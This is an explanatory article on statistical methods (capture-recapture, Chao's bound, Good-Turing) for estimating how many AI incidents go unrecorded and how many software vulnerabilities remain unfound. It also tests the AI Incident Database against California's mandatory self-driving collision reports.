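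The *sample coverage* method starts from the share of one list's entries that appear on at least one of the other two, which is 65% here. Two lists contain 123 distinct incidents, so the first estimate is 123 ÷ 0.65, or about 188. Adjusting for the dependence between lists seen in their pairwise overlaps raises the estimate to 235. The method performs better than Lincoln-Petersen, but obscure incidents contribute so few entries that they barely affect the coverage figure.

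The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound needs only the number of incidents on exactly one list (f₁) and on exactly two (f₂). For k lists:

**missed ≥ (k − 1) ÷ (2k) × f₁² ÷ f₂**

In the example, 83 incidents are on exactly one list and 46 on exactly two, so at least 50 are missing and the total is at least about 200. The bound holds here because it allows incidents to differ in their chance of being recorded. It does assume that each incident's chance is the same on every list, and that appearing on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on another. If contributors to one database deliberately skip incidents that another already has, f₁ rises, f₂ falls, and the lower bound can exceed the true total. Unrecognised duplicates have the same effect.

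Adding lists doesn't always produce a usable overlap. Peru's truth commission used capture-recapture to estimate from roughly 24,000 records that about 69,000 people died in the country's internal conflict. The commission's own list contained many killings by the Shining Path guerrillas, but the other lists contained few, so they were little help in estimating how many of those killings the commission had missed.

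### Counting people killed by American police

Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, compared two official US lists of homicides by police, the Justice Department's Arrest-Related Deaths programme and the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. They estimated that there were 7,427 such deaths, that the Justice Department's list had caught 49% of them and the FBI's 46%, and that 2,103 (28%) were on neither list.

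The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which estimates deaths in armed conflicts, objected that the result required the lists to be independent. In HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, Lum and Ball considered independence unlikely because the group's studies with more lists had typically found substantial positive dependence. They also noted that officials in 26 of the 50 states had relied solely on public media to find deaths for the Justice Department's list, and that a death prominent enough to reach the media was probably more likely to reach the FBI as well.

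The released data contained 1,681 deaths on both lists, 1,939 only on the Justice Department's and 1,704 only on the FBI's. To estimate the dependence between the lists, Lum and Ball borrowed values from studies of homicides in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria that used three or more lists. In each country, between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists showed positive dependence. With these values, the estimated American total rose to about 10,000, and the estimated share of deaths on neither list rose from 28% to 47%.

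An odds ratio of about 2.4 is enough to produce that change, so a moderate dependence between the lists, which can't be detected from two lists alone, changed the estimate by more than 2,500 deaths. Using dependence values from wars is debatable, though Lum and Ball argue that Colombia is a close parallel because its lists include one from the police and one compiled from media and other non-government reports. Their result is better evidence that the original estimate was sensitive to dependence between the lists than that the true number was 10,000.

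Another problem was that some police agencies had reported no deaths to either list, perhaps because they had none or because they didn't take part. When Banks and colleagues adjusted for such agencies, their estimate of the Justice Department's coverage fell from 49% to 36%, which would also imply about 10,000 deaths. This correction and the one for dependence address different gaps, so both could apply. Lum and Ball note that agencies' failure to report could make the true number 30% higher than their own estimate.

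The Counted, a database that The Guardian compiled from news reports, later provided a partial check. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared it with death certificates. To give both lists the same scope, the study removed 60 of The Counted's 1,146 deaths for 2015, such as killings by officers in domestic violence.

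| | Deaths in 2015 |
|---|---|
| In The Counted only | 599 |
| Identified by death certificates only | 36 |
| On both lists | 487 |
| Estimated to be on neither | 44 |
| Estimated total | 1,166 |

The Counted alone had 1,086 eligible deaths in one year, while the original official estimate averaged about 930 a year. The years and areas covered differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that the official figure was too low. Lum and Ball's estimate averages 1,250 a year, and Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Correction* that this is higher than their own estimate.

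The 2015 estimate depended partly on how the researchers treated unmatched cases. They could not find death records for 95 of The Counted's cases, so they assumed that death certificates had identified police involvement in 45% of them, the same share as among the matched cases. If they had instead treated all 95 as missing from the official list, m would have fallen from 487 to 444 and the estimated total would have risen from 1,166 to about 1,279.

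Feldman and colleagues also calculated a "maximum plausible" total of 1,233, using 0.93 as the strongest dependence that Lum and Ball had reported. But Lum and Ball's 0.93 is the share of pairs of lists in Kosovo with positive dependence, not a measure of its strength. The 1,233 is therefore just the total for an odds ratio of about 2.5, not a maximum. An odds ratio of 7.5, as in the invented example, would give a total of about 1,450.

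That is only a quarter above the original estimate, whereas the same odds ratio nearly tripled the total in the invented example. Dependence changes the estimate less here because the news list contains so many of the deaths found in death certificates. AI incident databases probably cover a much smaller share of incidents.

### Applying the method to the AIID and AIM

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents as of December 2026. The calculation would be simple if we knew how many incidents appear in both the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). If 80% of the AIID's incidents were among the 9,218 that Mengesha and colleagues counted in AIM, the estimated total would be about 11,500, and if 50% were, it would be about 18,400. Neither figure would be trustworthy, because several errors affect the estimate in opposite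 directions.

Shared news sources lower the capture-recapture estimate. An incident that no journalist reported has little chance of reaching either database, so the estimate is closer to the number of incidents in the news than to the number that occurred.

The problem is worse when one list contains another. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, so comparing the two would suggest that almost nothing was missing. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) describes a merged dataset of 279,485 aviation accidents and other occurrences. Kolomiiets had planned to estimate what the dataset missed by comparing it with two global accident lists, but dropped the plan because the dataset already included both. A log-linear model would not have helped, because it can allow for dependence between lists only when they are separate.

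Missed matches raise the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 27 of the 37 shared incidents in the invented example, the estimate is 80 × 80 ÷ 27, or 237 instead of 173. Duplicate entries, which are common in AIM, also raise it. If the second list's 80 incidents appear as 120 entries and nobody merges them, the estimate becomes 80 × 120 ÷ 37, or 259.

Both errors happen to move the estimate closer to the true 500. An analyst who missed 24 of the 37 matches would get 492, but only because poor matching had cancelled out the effect of dependence. With real databases, nobody would know whether the errors had cancelled out or which was larger.

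### Matching incidents described in words

AI incidents are harder to match across databases than deaths because most have only a headline and a description, while a death record has a name and a date of birth. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIID and the AIAAIC repository use different data fields and have slightly different scopes. AIAAIC also accepts controversies about AI, which may not involve an event that the AIID would count. In the dataset behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, incidents from AIM have full dates, but most of those from the AIID and AIAAIC have only a year, so dates can't establish whether two records of similar deepfake scams describe the same one.

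It can also be unclear what counts as the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes the AIID's category of "variants", events with similar causes, harms and systems to an incident already in the database. If AIM lists a variant as a separate incident, the analyst has to decide whether it matches the AIID's original entry. The paper also develops a way to link new reports automatically to existing AIID incidents, which researchers could adapt to compare databases.

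Automatic matching requires a threshold for how similar two descriptions must be. In *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) compared collections of statements about causes and effects, such as "virus causes sickness", and treated two descriptions as equivalent if a language model's similarity score exceeded 0.95. A stricter threshold would produce fewer matches and so a larger estimate of the total number of cause-effect links. They estimated that existing collections contained 0.198% of all such links, with an error of 0.174 percentage points. Because the error is nearly as large as the estimate, the total could be wrong by a factor of several even if the threshold was right.

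Checking the matches an algorithm makes doesn't reveal the ones it misses. Kolomiiets drew a random sample of 60 automatic merges in the aviation data and found no errors, which suggests that at most about 6% were wrong. But he did not measure how many true duplicates the procedure missed, and it deliberately leaves doubtful records unmerged. This is sensible for a public archive, where a false merge destroys information, but it biases a capture-recapture estimate upwards.

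Researchers who merge databases have already done much of the matching that capture-recapture requires, but they don't always keep a count of the incidents that appear in more than one database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists 1,143 incidents from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These add up to its deduplicated total of 1,331, so each incident is counted under only one database and the figures don't show how many were in two or three. Publishing every source for each incident would let others calculate the overlap.

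### Why reports per incident are no substitute

Capture-recapture can also work with a single list if the list records how often each case turned up. Nichols describes health studies that count how many people had one recorded encounter, such as a blood test or hospital visit, how many had two, and so on, and use those counts to estimate how many had none.

*From Incidents to Insights* counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in the AIID, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. These reports can't be treated as separate captures when applying Chao's bound, because one prolific contributor often submits many of an incident's reports. One such contributor told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

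The number of reports therefore depends on a contributor's habits after an incident has been found. Suppose 300 incidents have one report (f₁) and 150 have two (f₂). With many possible reports per incident, Chao's bound is close to f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), which gives 300 missed incidents. If an editor then adds a second article to 200 of the incidents that had only one, f₁ falls to 100 and f₂ rises to 350. The bound falls to 14, even though the database contains the same incidents and is missing as many as before.

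### A design with less dependent lists

A better study would use lists whose compilers find incidents in different ways, and would cover a narrow category of incident, such as injuries to US users who followed a chatbot's medical advice in a given year.

| List | How an incident gets onto it | Main source of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | An injured person sues | Journalists read lawsuits, and publicity attracts more claimants |
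| Regulator reports | A company, doctor or patient reports it | News stories prompt reports, and regulators' announcements prompt news |
| Insurance claims | A policyholder claims for a loss | Many liability claims begin as lawsuits |
| User survey | A randomly chosen person describes it | Little, apart from publicity helping people recognise that AI was involved |

None of these lists is fully independent of the press, but incidents can reach the last three without a journalist reporting them. The usefulness of those three depends on whether an analyst can see individual cases and match them across lists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses totals, such as counts of content notices under EU law and reports to a US child-protection centre, which can't be matched in this way. Several users may send notices about the same content, and the published figures don't link platforms' actions to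 particular notices.

The survey matters most, because a random sample gives obscure incidents the same chance of selection as famous ones. Suppose it finds 50 people with a qualifying injury, and 2 of them are in a database that holds 80 such injuries. The database then contains about 4% of cases, which implies about 2,000 injuries. But with only two matches, the plausible range is about 600 to 16,000. The survey also can't reach people who died, and some respondents will misremember what happened or wrongly blame the chatbot.

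The study could proceed as follows.

1. Write one definition of a qualifying injury and remove everything outside it from every list.
2. Freeze all the lists on the same date, and record where each entry came from, so that entries copied from another list can be excluded.
3. Merge duplicates within each list before comparing lists.
4. Have two people match the cases separately, and calculate the total under both a strict and a generous rule for doubtful matches.
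5. Estimate severe and minor injuries separately if each group has enough matches.
6. Fit several log-linear models, and report how far their totals differ alongside Chao's lower bound.
7. Recalculate the total for a range of dependence that the data can't rule out.

Keeping names and medical details private may be the hardest practical obstacle. Feldman and colleagues solved a similar problem by submitting names and birth years to a restricted government index of deaths. A trusted organisation could do similar matching for insurers and regulators without publishing the cases.

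For the last step, the analyst could borrow odds ratios from subjects with more lists, as Lum and Ball did. In the 500-incident example, the same two lists give an estimated total of 173 if the odds ratio is 1 and about 520 if it is 8.

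## Estimating vulnerabilities not yet found

Capture-recapture compares databases, but similar reasoning applies to bug reports for a single product, because independent finders sometimes report the same flaw. The rate of these duplicate reports can help show whether a product has few CVE entries because it has few flaws or because few people have looked.

### Few flaws or little searching

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, had few reported vulnerabilities until April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read servers' private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) counts 66 vulnerability reports in the roughly 16 years before the disclosure and 110 in the five years after. Before Heartbleed, the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had no full-time developers. Afterwards,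 funders paid for four developers and an audit of the code.

Many of the vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL after Heartbleed were in old code. Version 0.9.8, first released in 2005, eventually had 103 known vulnerabilities, more than people had reported in all versions combined before Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may simply mean that a project puts little effort into finding them.

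*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) also found that the number of vulnerability fixes at Mozilla and at Apache Tomcat, a web server, changed in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may have produced more fixes, or a batch of new flaws may have drawn in more people to fix them.

### What repeat reports reveal

Suppose two AI coding agents, E and F, each have 12 known flaws and a CVE count of 12. E's flaws were each reported once. Since every report found a new flaw, many more probably remain. F's flaws were reported 100 times in total, at least twice each. People who look at F keep finding the same 12, so few flaws of the kind they can find are left.

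The *Good-Turing estimate* estimates the probability that the next valid report will describe a new flaw. For example, a bug-hunting campaign might receive 200 valid reports of 120 distinct flaws. Eighty flaws have one report each, 25 have two each, and the other 15 account for the remaining 70 reports.

**chance that the next report is new ≈ flaws with one report ÷ all reports = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%**

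Of the 200 reports, 80 describe a flaw that appears in none of the other 199. The next report will relate to these 200 in much the same way as each of them relates to the other 199, so it has about a 40% chance of describing a flaw that nobody has reported. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. With only 200 reports, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%.

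Chao's lower bound, which also works on repeat reports, gives the number of flaws:

**total ≥ 120 + 80² ÷ (2 × 25) = 120 + 128 = 248**

At least 128 flaws, or just over half of the total, are therefore still unfound. They would account for only 40% of the next reports because they are harder to find.

If exactly 128 vulnerabilities remain and all are equally hard to find, another 200 reports would reveal about 60 of them, and the 200 after that about 32.

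### How often people find the same flaw twice

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed data on 207 exploits that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system, and these exploits used *zero-days*, flaws with no public fix. They define the collision rate as the share of such a stockpile that outsiders find and disclose in a given period. The median rate was 0.87% for 90 days and 5.76% for a year. Over all 14 years, the rate was about 40%.

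The same data also support a higher figure of about 13.5% a year. This is the rate implied by a model with a constant risk of disclosure, in which the exploits stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The model used only the 127 exploits that were clearly still secret or clearly public and had a known date of discovery. The 5.76% figure came from a stockpile that also included exploits of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code.

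*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts a flaw as rediscovered if two parties report it to the developer before the public learns of it. It includes only high- and critical-severity flaws, apart from some medium-severity ones in OpenSSL.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
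| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The gap between the two studies is widest over short periods. Within three months, other finders had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with under 1% of RAND's stockpile.

Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each study counted. RAND's exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret and work in an attack, while Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw that reached the developer. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-hunting programmes, suggest that less serious flaws are rediscovered more often, with a rate of 16.9% for the most severe of five tiers and 28.1% for the second.

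The two studies also count different events. RAND counts only discoveries that become public, so its figure doesn't directly measure how often a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. Herr and colleagues include discoveries by the developer's own staff and testing tools, but they stop counting once a fix is public.

Poor records can make the rediscovery rate look too low or too high. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Google's automated testing had filed some Chrome flaws more than once, and Herr and colleagues had to remove these duplicates in a revised edition.

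*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox are to find.

 
That 2023 study concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to discover the ones that remain.

### Repeat finds by AI

In 2026, other developers besides Linus Torvalds described repeat reports from people using AI tools. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups were reporting the same issue during the embargo, the period when developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it. Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), replied that the Linux kernel was receiving duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba,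 a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

The one-third figure is well above 12.7%, but it is one developer's impression and isn't limited to serious flaws. It could be high because finders are running out of easy flaws in Samba, or because they are using the same few models, which find the same flaws.

Repeated scans of the same code show how consistent a model's findings are. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan of JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 model findings that matched those of Snyk's rule-based scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that matched none of the scanner's findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

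Some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but others may be false alarms. False alarms can badly distort the estimates because they seldom repeat. Bagnall says that Samba's invalid reports so far each seem to be invalid in a different way. If 30 of the 80 single reports in the 200-report campaign turn out to be invalid, the chance that the next valid report is new falls from 40% to 29%, and Chao's bound falls from 248 flaws to 140.

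Little published evidence exists on how much the vulnerabilities found by different models overlap. A web summary, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic's Mythos had already found, in three out of three runs. For a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, it lists exact matches only for Claude. The testers started from flaws they already knew about, so these results don't measure how often two models searching freely would find the same ones.

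### Discovery curves

A monthly chart of CVEs reflects both how hard flaws are to find and how many people are looking. A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct flaws found against effort, such as hours of review or the number of test inputs. If the code stays the same, the curve flattens as the easy flaws run out. In the 200-report example, it rises by 120 flaws over the first 200 reports, about 60 over the next 200 and about 32 over the 200 after that.

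Measuring discoveries by calendar time can hide this flattening. Suppose a project finds 10 flaws a year for three years, while review time rises from 1,000 hours to 2,000 and then 4,000. The yearly rate is steady, but the number of flaws found per 1,000 hours drops from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritised security, was becoming safer with age. The study traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years to the version in which each first appeared. The original code contained 87 of them, and later versions introduced the other 53. Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original code, which implies that about 42 remained.

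Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so the fall could mean that people had lost interest in searching. Their counts by version allow a partial check of this.

| Versions in which developers fixed the flaws | Flaws in original code | Flaws in newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 |
| 3.0 to 3.7 | 32 | 35 |

The total barely changed, from 73 to 67, so people hadn't stopped looking. But they may have shifted their attention to the newer code, which would also reduce the number of vulnerabilities found in the old code.

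Eric Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no clear decline for three of four operating systems, but Ozment and Schechter point out that its data did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It found that both became more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

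Effort is easier to measure when a machine does the searching. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software to see what breaks. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist sampling insects. Each input is an insect, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code, is a species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will trigger a behaviour the fuzzer hasn't seen.

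This is useful even if the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities. Suppose it has tried a billion inputs, and 10 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is about 10 in a billion, or 1 in 100 million, so the chance that it reveals a vulnerability should be no higher. Böhme checked such estimates on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. Their bias shrank as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chose its inputs partly from earlier results.

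A flaw that each input has a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering can still be triggered often. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Split evenly among 50 projects, that would be 200 billion inputs each, enough to trigger such a flaw about 2,000 times a day. An attacker who understands the code can also construct an input that triggers the flaw.

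For AI finders, effort can be measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. In a 2026 test, Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents working separately. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the cooperating agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Many more flaws probably remained within their reach, although the agents may also have become better at searching as they shared tools.

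The separate agents and the cooperating agents found surprisingly few of the same vulnerabilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that each separate agent had its own section of the code, while the cooperating agents could search anywhere, which may partly explain the small overlap.

### What breaks the estimates

Good-Turing and Chao's bound both treat reports as independent draws from a fixed pool of flaws, but developers remove flaws from the pool by fixing them. Few people report a flaw after its fix is public. As a result, many flaws have only one report because developers fixed them quickly.

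Of the 1,798 flaws in the Chrome data, 1,603 had one report and roughly 156 had exactly two. Chao's formula would imply that more than 8,000 serious flaws were still to be found, but quick fixes could account for much of that number. A company could avoid this distortion by running a campaign on a frozen copy of its code, keeping the reports secret until the end and paying for duplicate reports.

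New code adds new flaws. If developers introduce 20 flaws for every 20 that people find, the discovery curve may never flatten, however thorough the search. Ozment and Schechter dealt with this by analysing the original code separately, which requires working out when each flaw first appeared.

Finders may concentrate on particular parts of a product, besides favouring popular products. Version 2.4 of OpenBSD introduced encryption software, and people found 33 flaws per million lines of the new code in that version, compared with 8.6 per million in the original code. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security features attract extra attention. If everyone searches an app's login page, they will increasingly find the same flaws there, and a low Good-Turing estimate will be almost no evidence about the rest of the app.

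Cooperation has the opposite effect. Agents that can read each other's findings on a forum have little reason to report the same flaw twice, so the estimated number of undiscovered flaws will be huge even if few remain.

Copies of one AI model may share blind spots. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a bug-finding system that combines fixed rules with a language model. In ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, the total number of findings was fairly stable, but the findings themselves varied, and each repeat added fewer new ones. In every scan, the same fixed filter discarded 21,584 of the 30,594 possible matches before the model saw them. Repeating the scan would never reveal a real flaw among those, so the decline in new findings does not show that the search was nearly complete.

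Suppose a program has 400 flaws, and one popular model can recognise only 100 of them, all equally easily. After 500 reports from people using that model, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report contains a new flaw would be under 1%, and Chao's lower bound on the total number of flaws would be close to 100. The Good-Turing estimate would be right for the next report from that model, but an attacker with a different model or approach could still find some of the other 300 flaws.

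Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a useful total to estimate, arguing that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. The argument rests partly on a theorem that no general method can decide every question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a universal procedure for listing flaws, but it can't be used to work out how many flaws a particular program has. Spring's view is compatible with Chao's bound, which sets no maximum, and with Good-Turing, which doesn't require a finite total.

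### A 2026 bound on what users will meet

Before releasing software, a developer may care less about how many defects remain than about how many users will meet one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply Good-Turing to this question. Their July 2026 paper proposes the following bound:

**chance that a user meets a defect unseen in testing ≤ s ÷ n**

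Here *n* is the number of user encounters recorded in testing, and *s* is the number of defects that appear in exactly one of them. The formula is the same as before, but the sample now consists of ordinary use. A crash on the sign-in screen counts for more than a crash in an obscure menu because more people run into it.

The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, *s ÷ n* averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but *s ÷ n* was too low in 47% of samples. With 100 encounters, it was too low in 11%. A cautious developer would add a margin for chance. If the 200 reports in the earlier example were user encounters, using a 95% upper limit would raise the bound from 40% to about 48%.

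The method assumes that testers use the software as later users will, and that their encounters with defects are independent. It also needs automatic records of how many users each defect affects. A public bug list usually has one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it, so *s ÷ n* calculated from such a list would be 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the bound only on simulated data.

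In the simulations, every user meets a defect, but in real testing most users may meet none. Suppose 200 of a million testers each meet one defect, and 80 of the defects are met only once. Dividing 80 by the 200 encounters gives 40%, the estimated chance that the next encounter with a defect involves a new one. To estimate the share of all users who will meet a new defect, we should divide 80 by the million testers, which gives 0.008%.

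Fixing a known defect can also invalidate the bound. If 30% of testers hit a crash at sign-in, those testers can't reach a second crash on the next page. The sign-in crash appears many times, so it adds nothing to *s*. Once the developers fix it, up to 30% of users could hit the second crash, even if the bound was close to zero before the fix. The paper limits each estimate to the software in its current state, so developers need new test data after a fix.

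For security flaws, the hardest assumption to defend is that the next user will resemble the testers. Attackers look for inputs that ordinary users would never try, so a vulnerability can be dangerous even if testers would not find it in a million sessions.

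## A test against mandatory crash reports

Nobody has a complete list of AI harms, so analysts usually guess what share of them a database records. Automated driving comes closest to an exception because, as Santoro points out, regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven. In California, companies that test self-driving cars must report every collision within ten days and their autonomous miles once a year. A crash enters that record whether or not a journalist hears about it, so researchers can use it to check a database compiled from news reports.

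### Seventy-five incidents and 793 collisions

Abraham and colleagues compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with California's 793 collision reports. They report that the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. Monthly counts peaked at 4 incidents in the AIID and 22 collisions in the California reports.

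The monthly AIID and official counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AIID count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the official count (0.123 squared). Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because the highest correlation at any delay up to six months was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and it was not statistically significant.

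A list this short could never have followed the official count closely, though. Suppose California averages nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID records a random 8% of them. Chance would then limit the correlation to about 0.44, so the observed 0.123 should be compared with 0.44 rather than 1. The AIID still did worse than a random sample of its size, because the 95% interval around 0.123 runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.33, which is entirely below 0.44.

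### Agreement beyond chance

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and recent trend of the counts. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

Some of those matches would happen by luck. If each series spent 30% of its months in rapid expansion, for example, both would be in that phase together in 9% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such products for all six phases gives the agreement to expect by chance, which here was 9.7%, or about 8 months. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

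**kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

Kappa is 0 when two classifications agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is 0.062, so the AIID provides almost no information about the official phase.

Part of the low kappa comes from the rules for assigning phases. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put any month without incidents in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California's series was never in that phase, so the two could agree in at most 39 months, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.40. Within those 39 months, the phases matched a third of the time, against about a fifth expected by chance, which is still poor agreement. The phases are also sensitive to the analyst's choice of cut-offs. Raising one cut-off to 0.5 standard deviations moves 26 months, a fifth of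 the full AIID series, from one phase to another.

The last comparison used an algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in the average of a series.

| Shift | California's collisions | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the five official shifts appear in the AIID, and both matches may be coincidences. The six dates are exactly 10 or 15 months apart, which suggests that the software checked only every fifth month. That would leave about 14 possible dates, so two or more matches would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

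The clearest divergence involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the official record fell from 6 to 8 a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average for autonomous vehicle incidents rose slightly over the next six months because news coverage had surged. The rise was small enough to be chance, but nothing in the AIID showed that most of Cruise's collisions had stopped. (The official drop isn't a gain in safety per mile either, since the cars had left the road.)

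### Miles, minor bumps and hindsight

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage reports to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The AIID had 39 incidents in that period and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which the researchers take as a sign that growing deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the incidents.

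The evidence for a fall is weak. If the rate had no trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep 27% of the time (*p* = 0.274). The figures are compatible with anything from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.019. The raw count was also nearly flat over the same period, so there was no increase that deployment could explain.

The numerator and denominator don't match well either. The incidents come from several places but the miles only from California, which makes the rate too high. The recorded mileage also peaks in August 2023, although Waymo's driverless service kept growing after that, so the mileage data may omit many commercial miles. If so, the true rate fell faster than the paper estimates.

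A second difficulty is that California's mandatory reports include many trivial crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety research institute funded by US insurers, the state requires reports of any property damage, however small. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Journalists have no reason to cover such minor crashes, so a database built from news could record every serious crash and still correlate poorly with California's total.

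A fairer test would compare the AIID only with official injury crashes. The AIID severity labels that the paper used wouldn't help, because they rate incidents by their effect on national security. Under these labels, 96% of the incidents fall in the two lowest grades, and even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 don't count as severe.

Abraham and colleagues also report a more hopeful result, that expert reading of the same data recovers boundaries that the statistics miss. They set aside Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and read the remaining reports for signs that a company had started or stopped operating. They found three dates: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They write that the reading identified two of the most important shifts in the official series, presumably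 those of December 2021 and August 2023.

That standard is generous, because June 2022 is six months after the nearest official shift, and about three quarters of all the months in the period are at least that close to one. The experts were also the paper's own authors, who had the official record and knew Cruise's history. They deliberately left out the companies' safety reports, but they couldn't forget what they already knew. The test would be more convincing if it covered a technology with a less famous history and outside experts wrote down their dates from the AIID entries alone, before seeing the official figures.

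### Makers that learn of crashes automatically

Santoro's description of automated driving fits California better than the country as a whole. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The order doesn't require them to report miles driven or the number of vehicles.

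NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers robotaxis and other automated driving systems, along with "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

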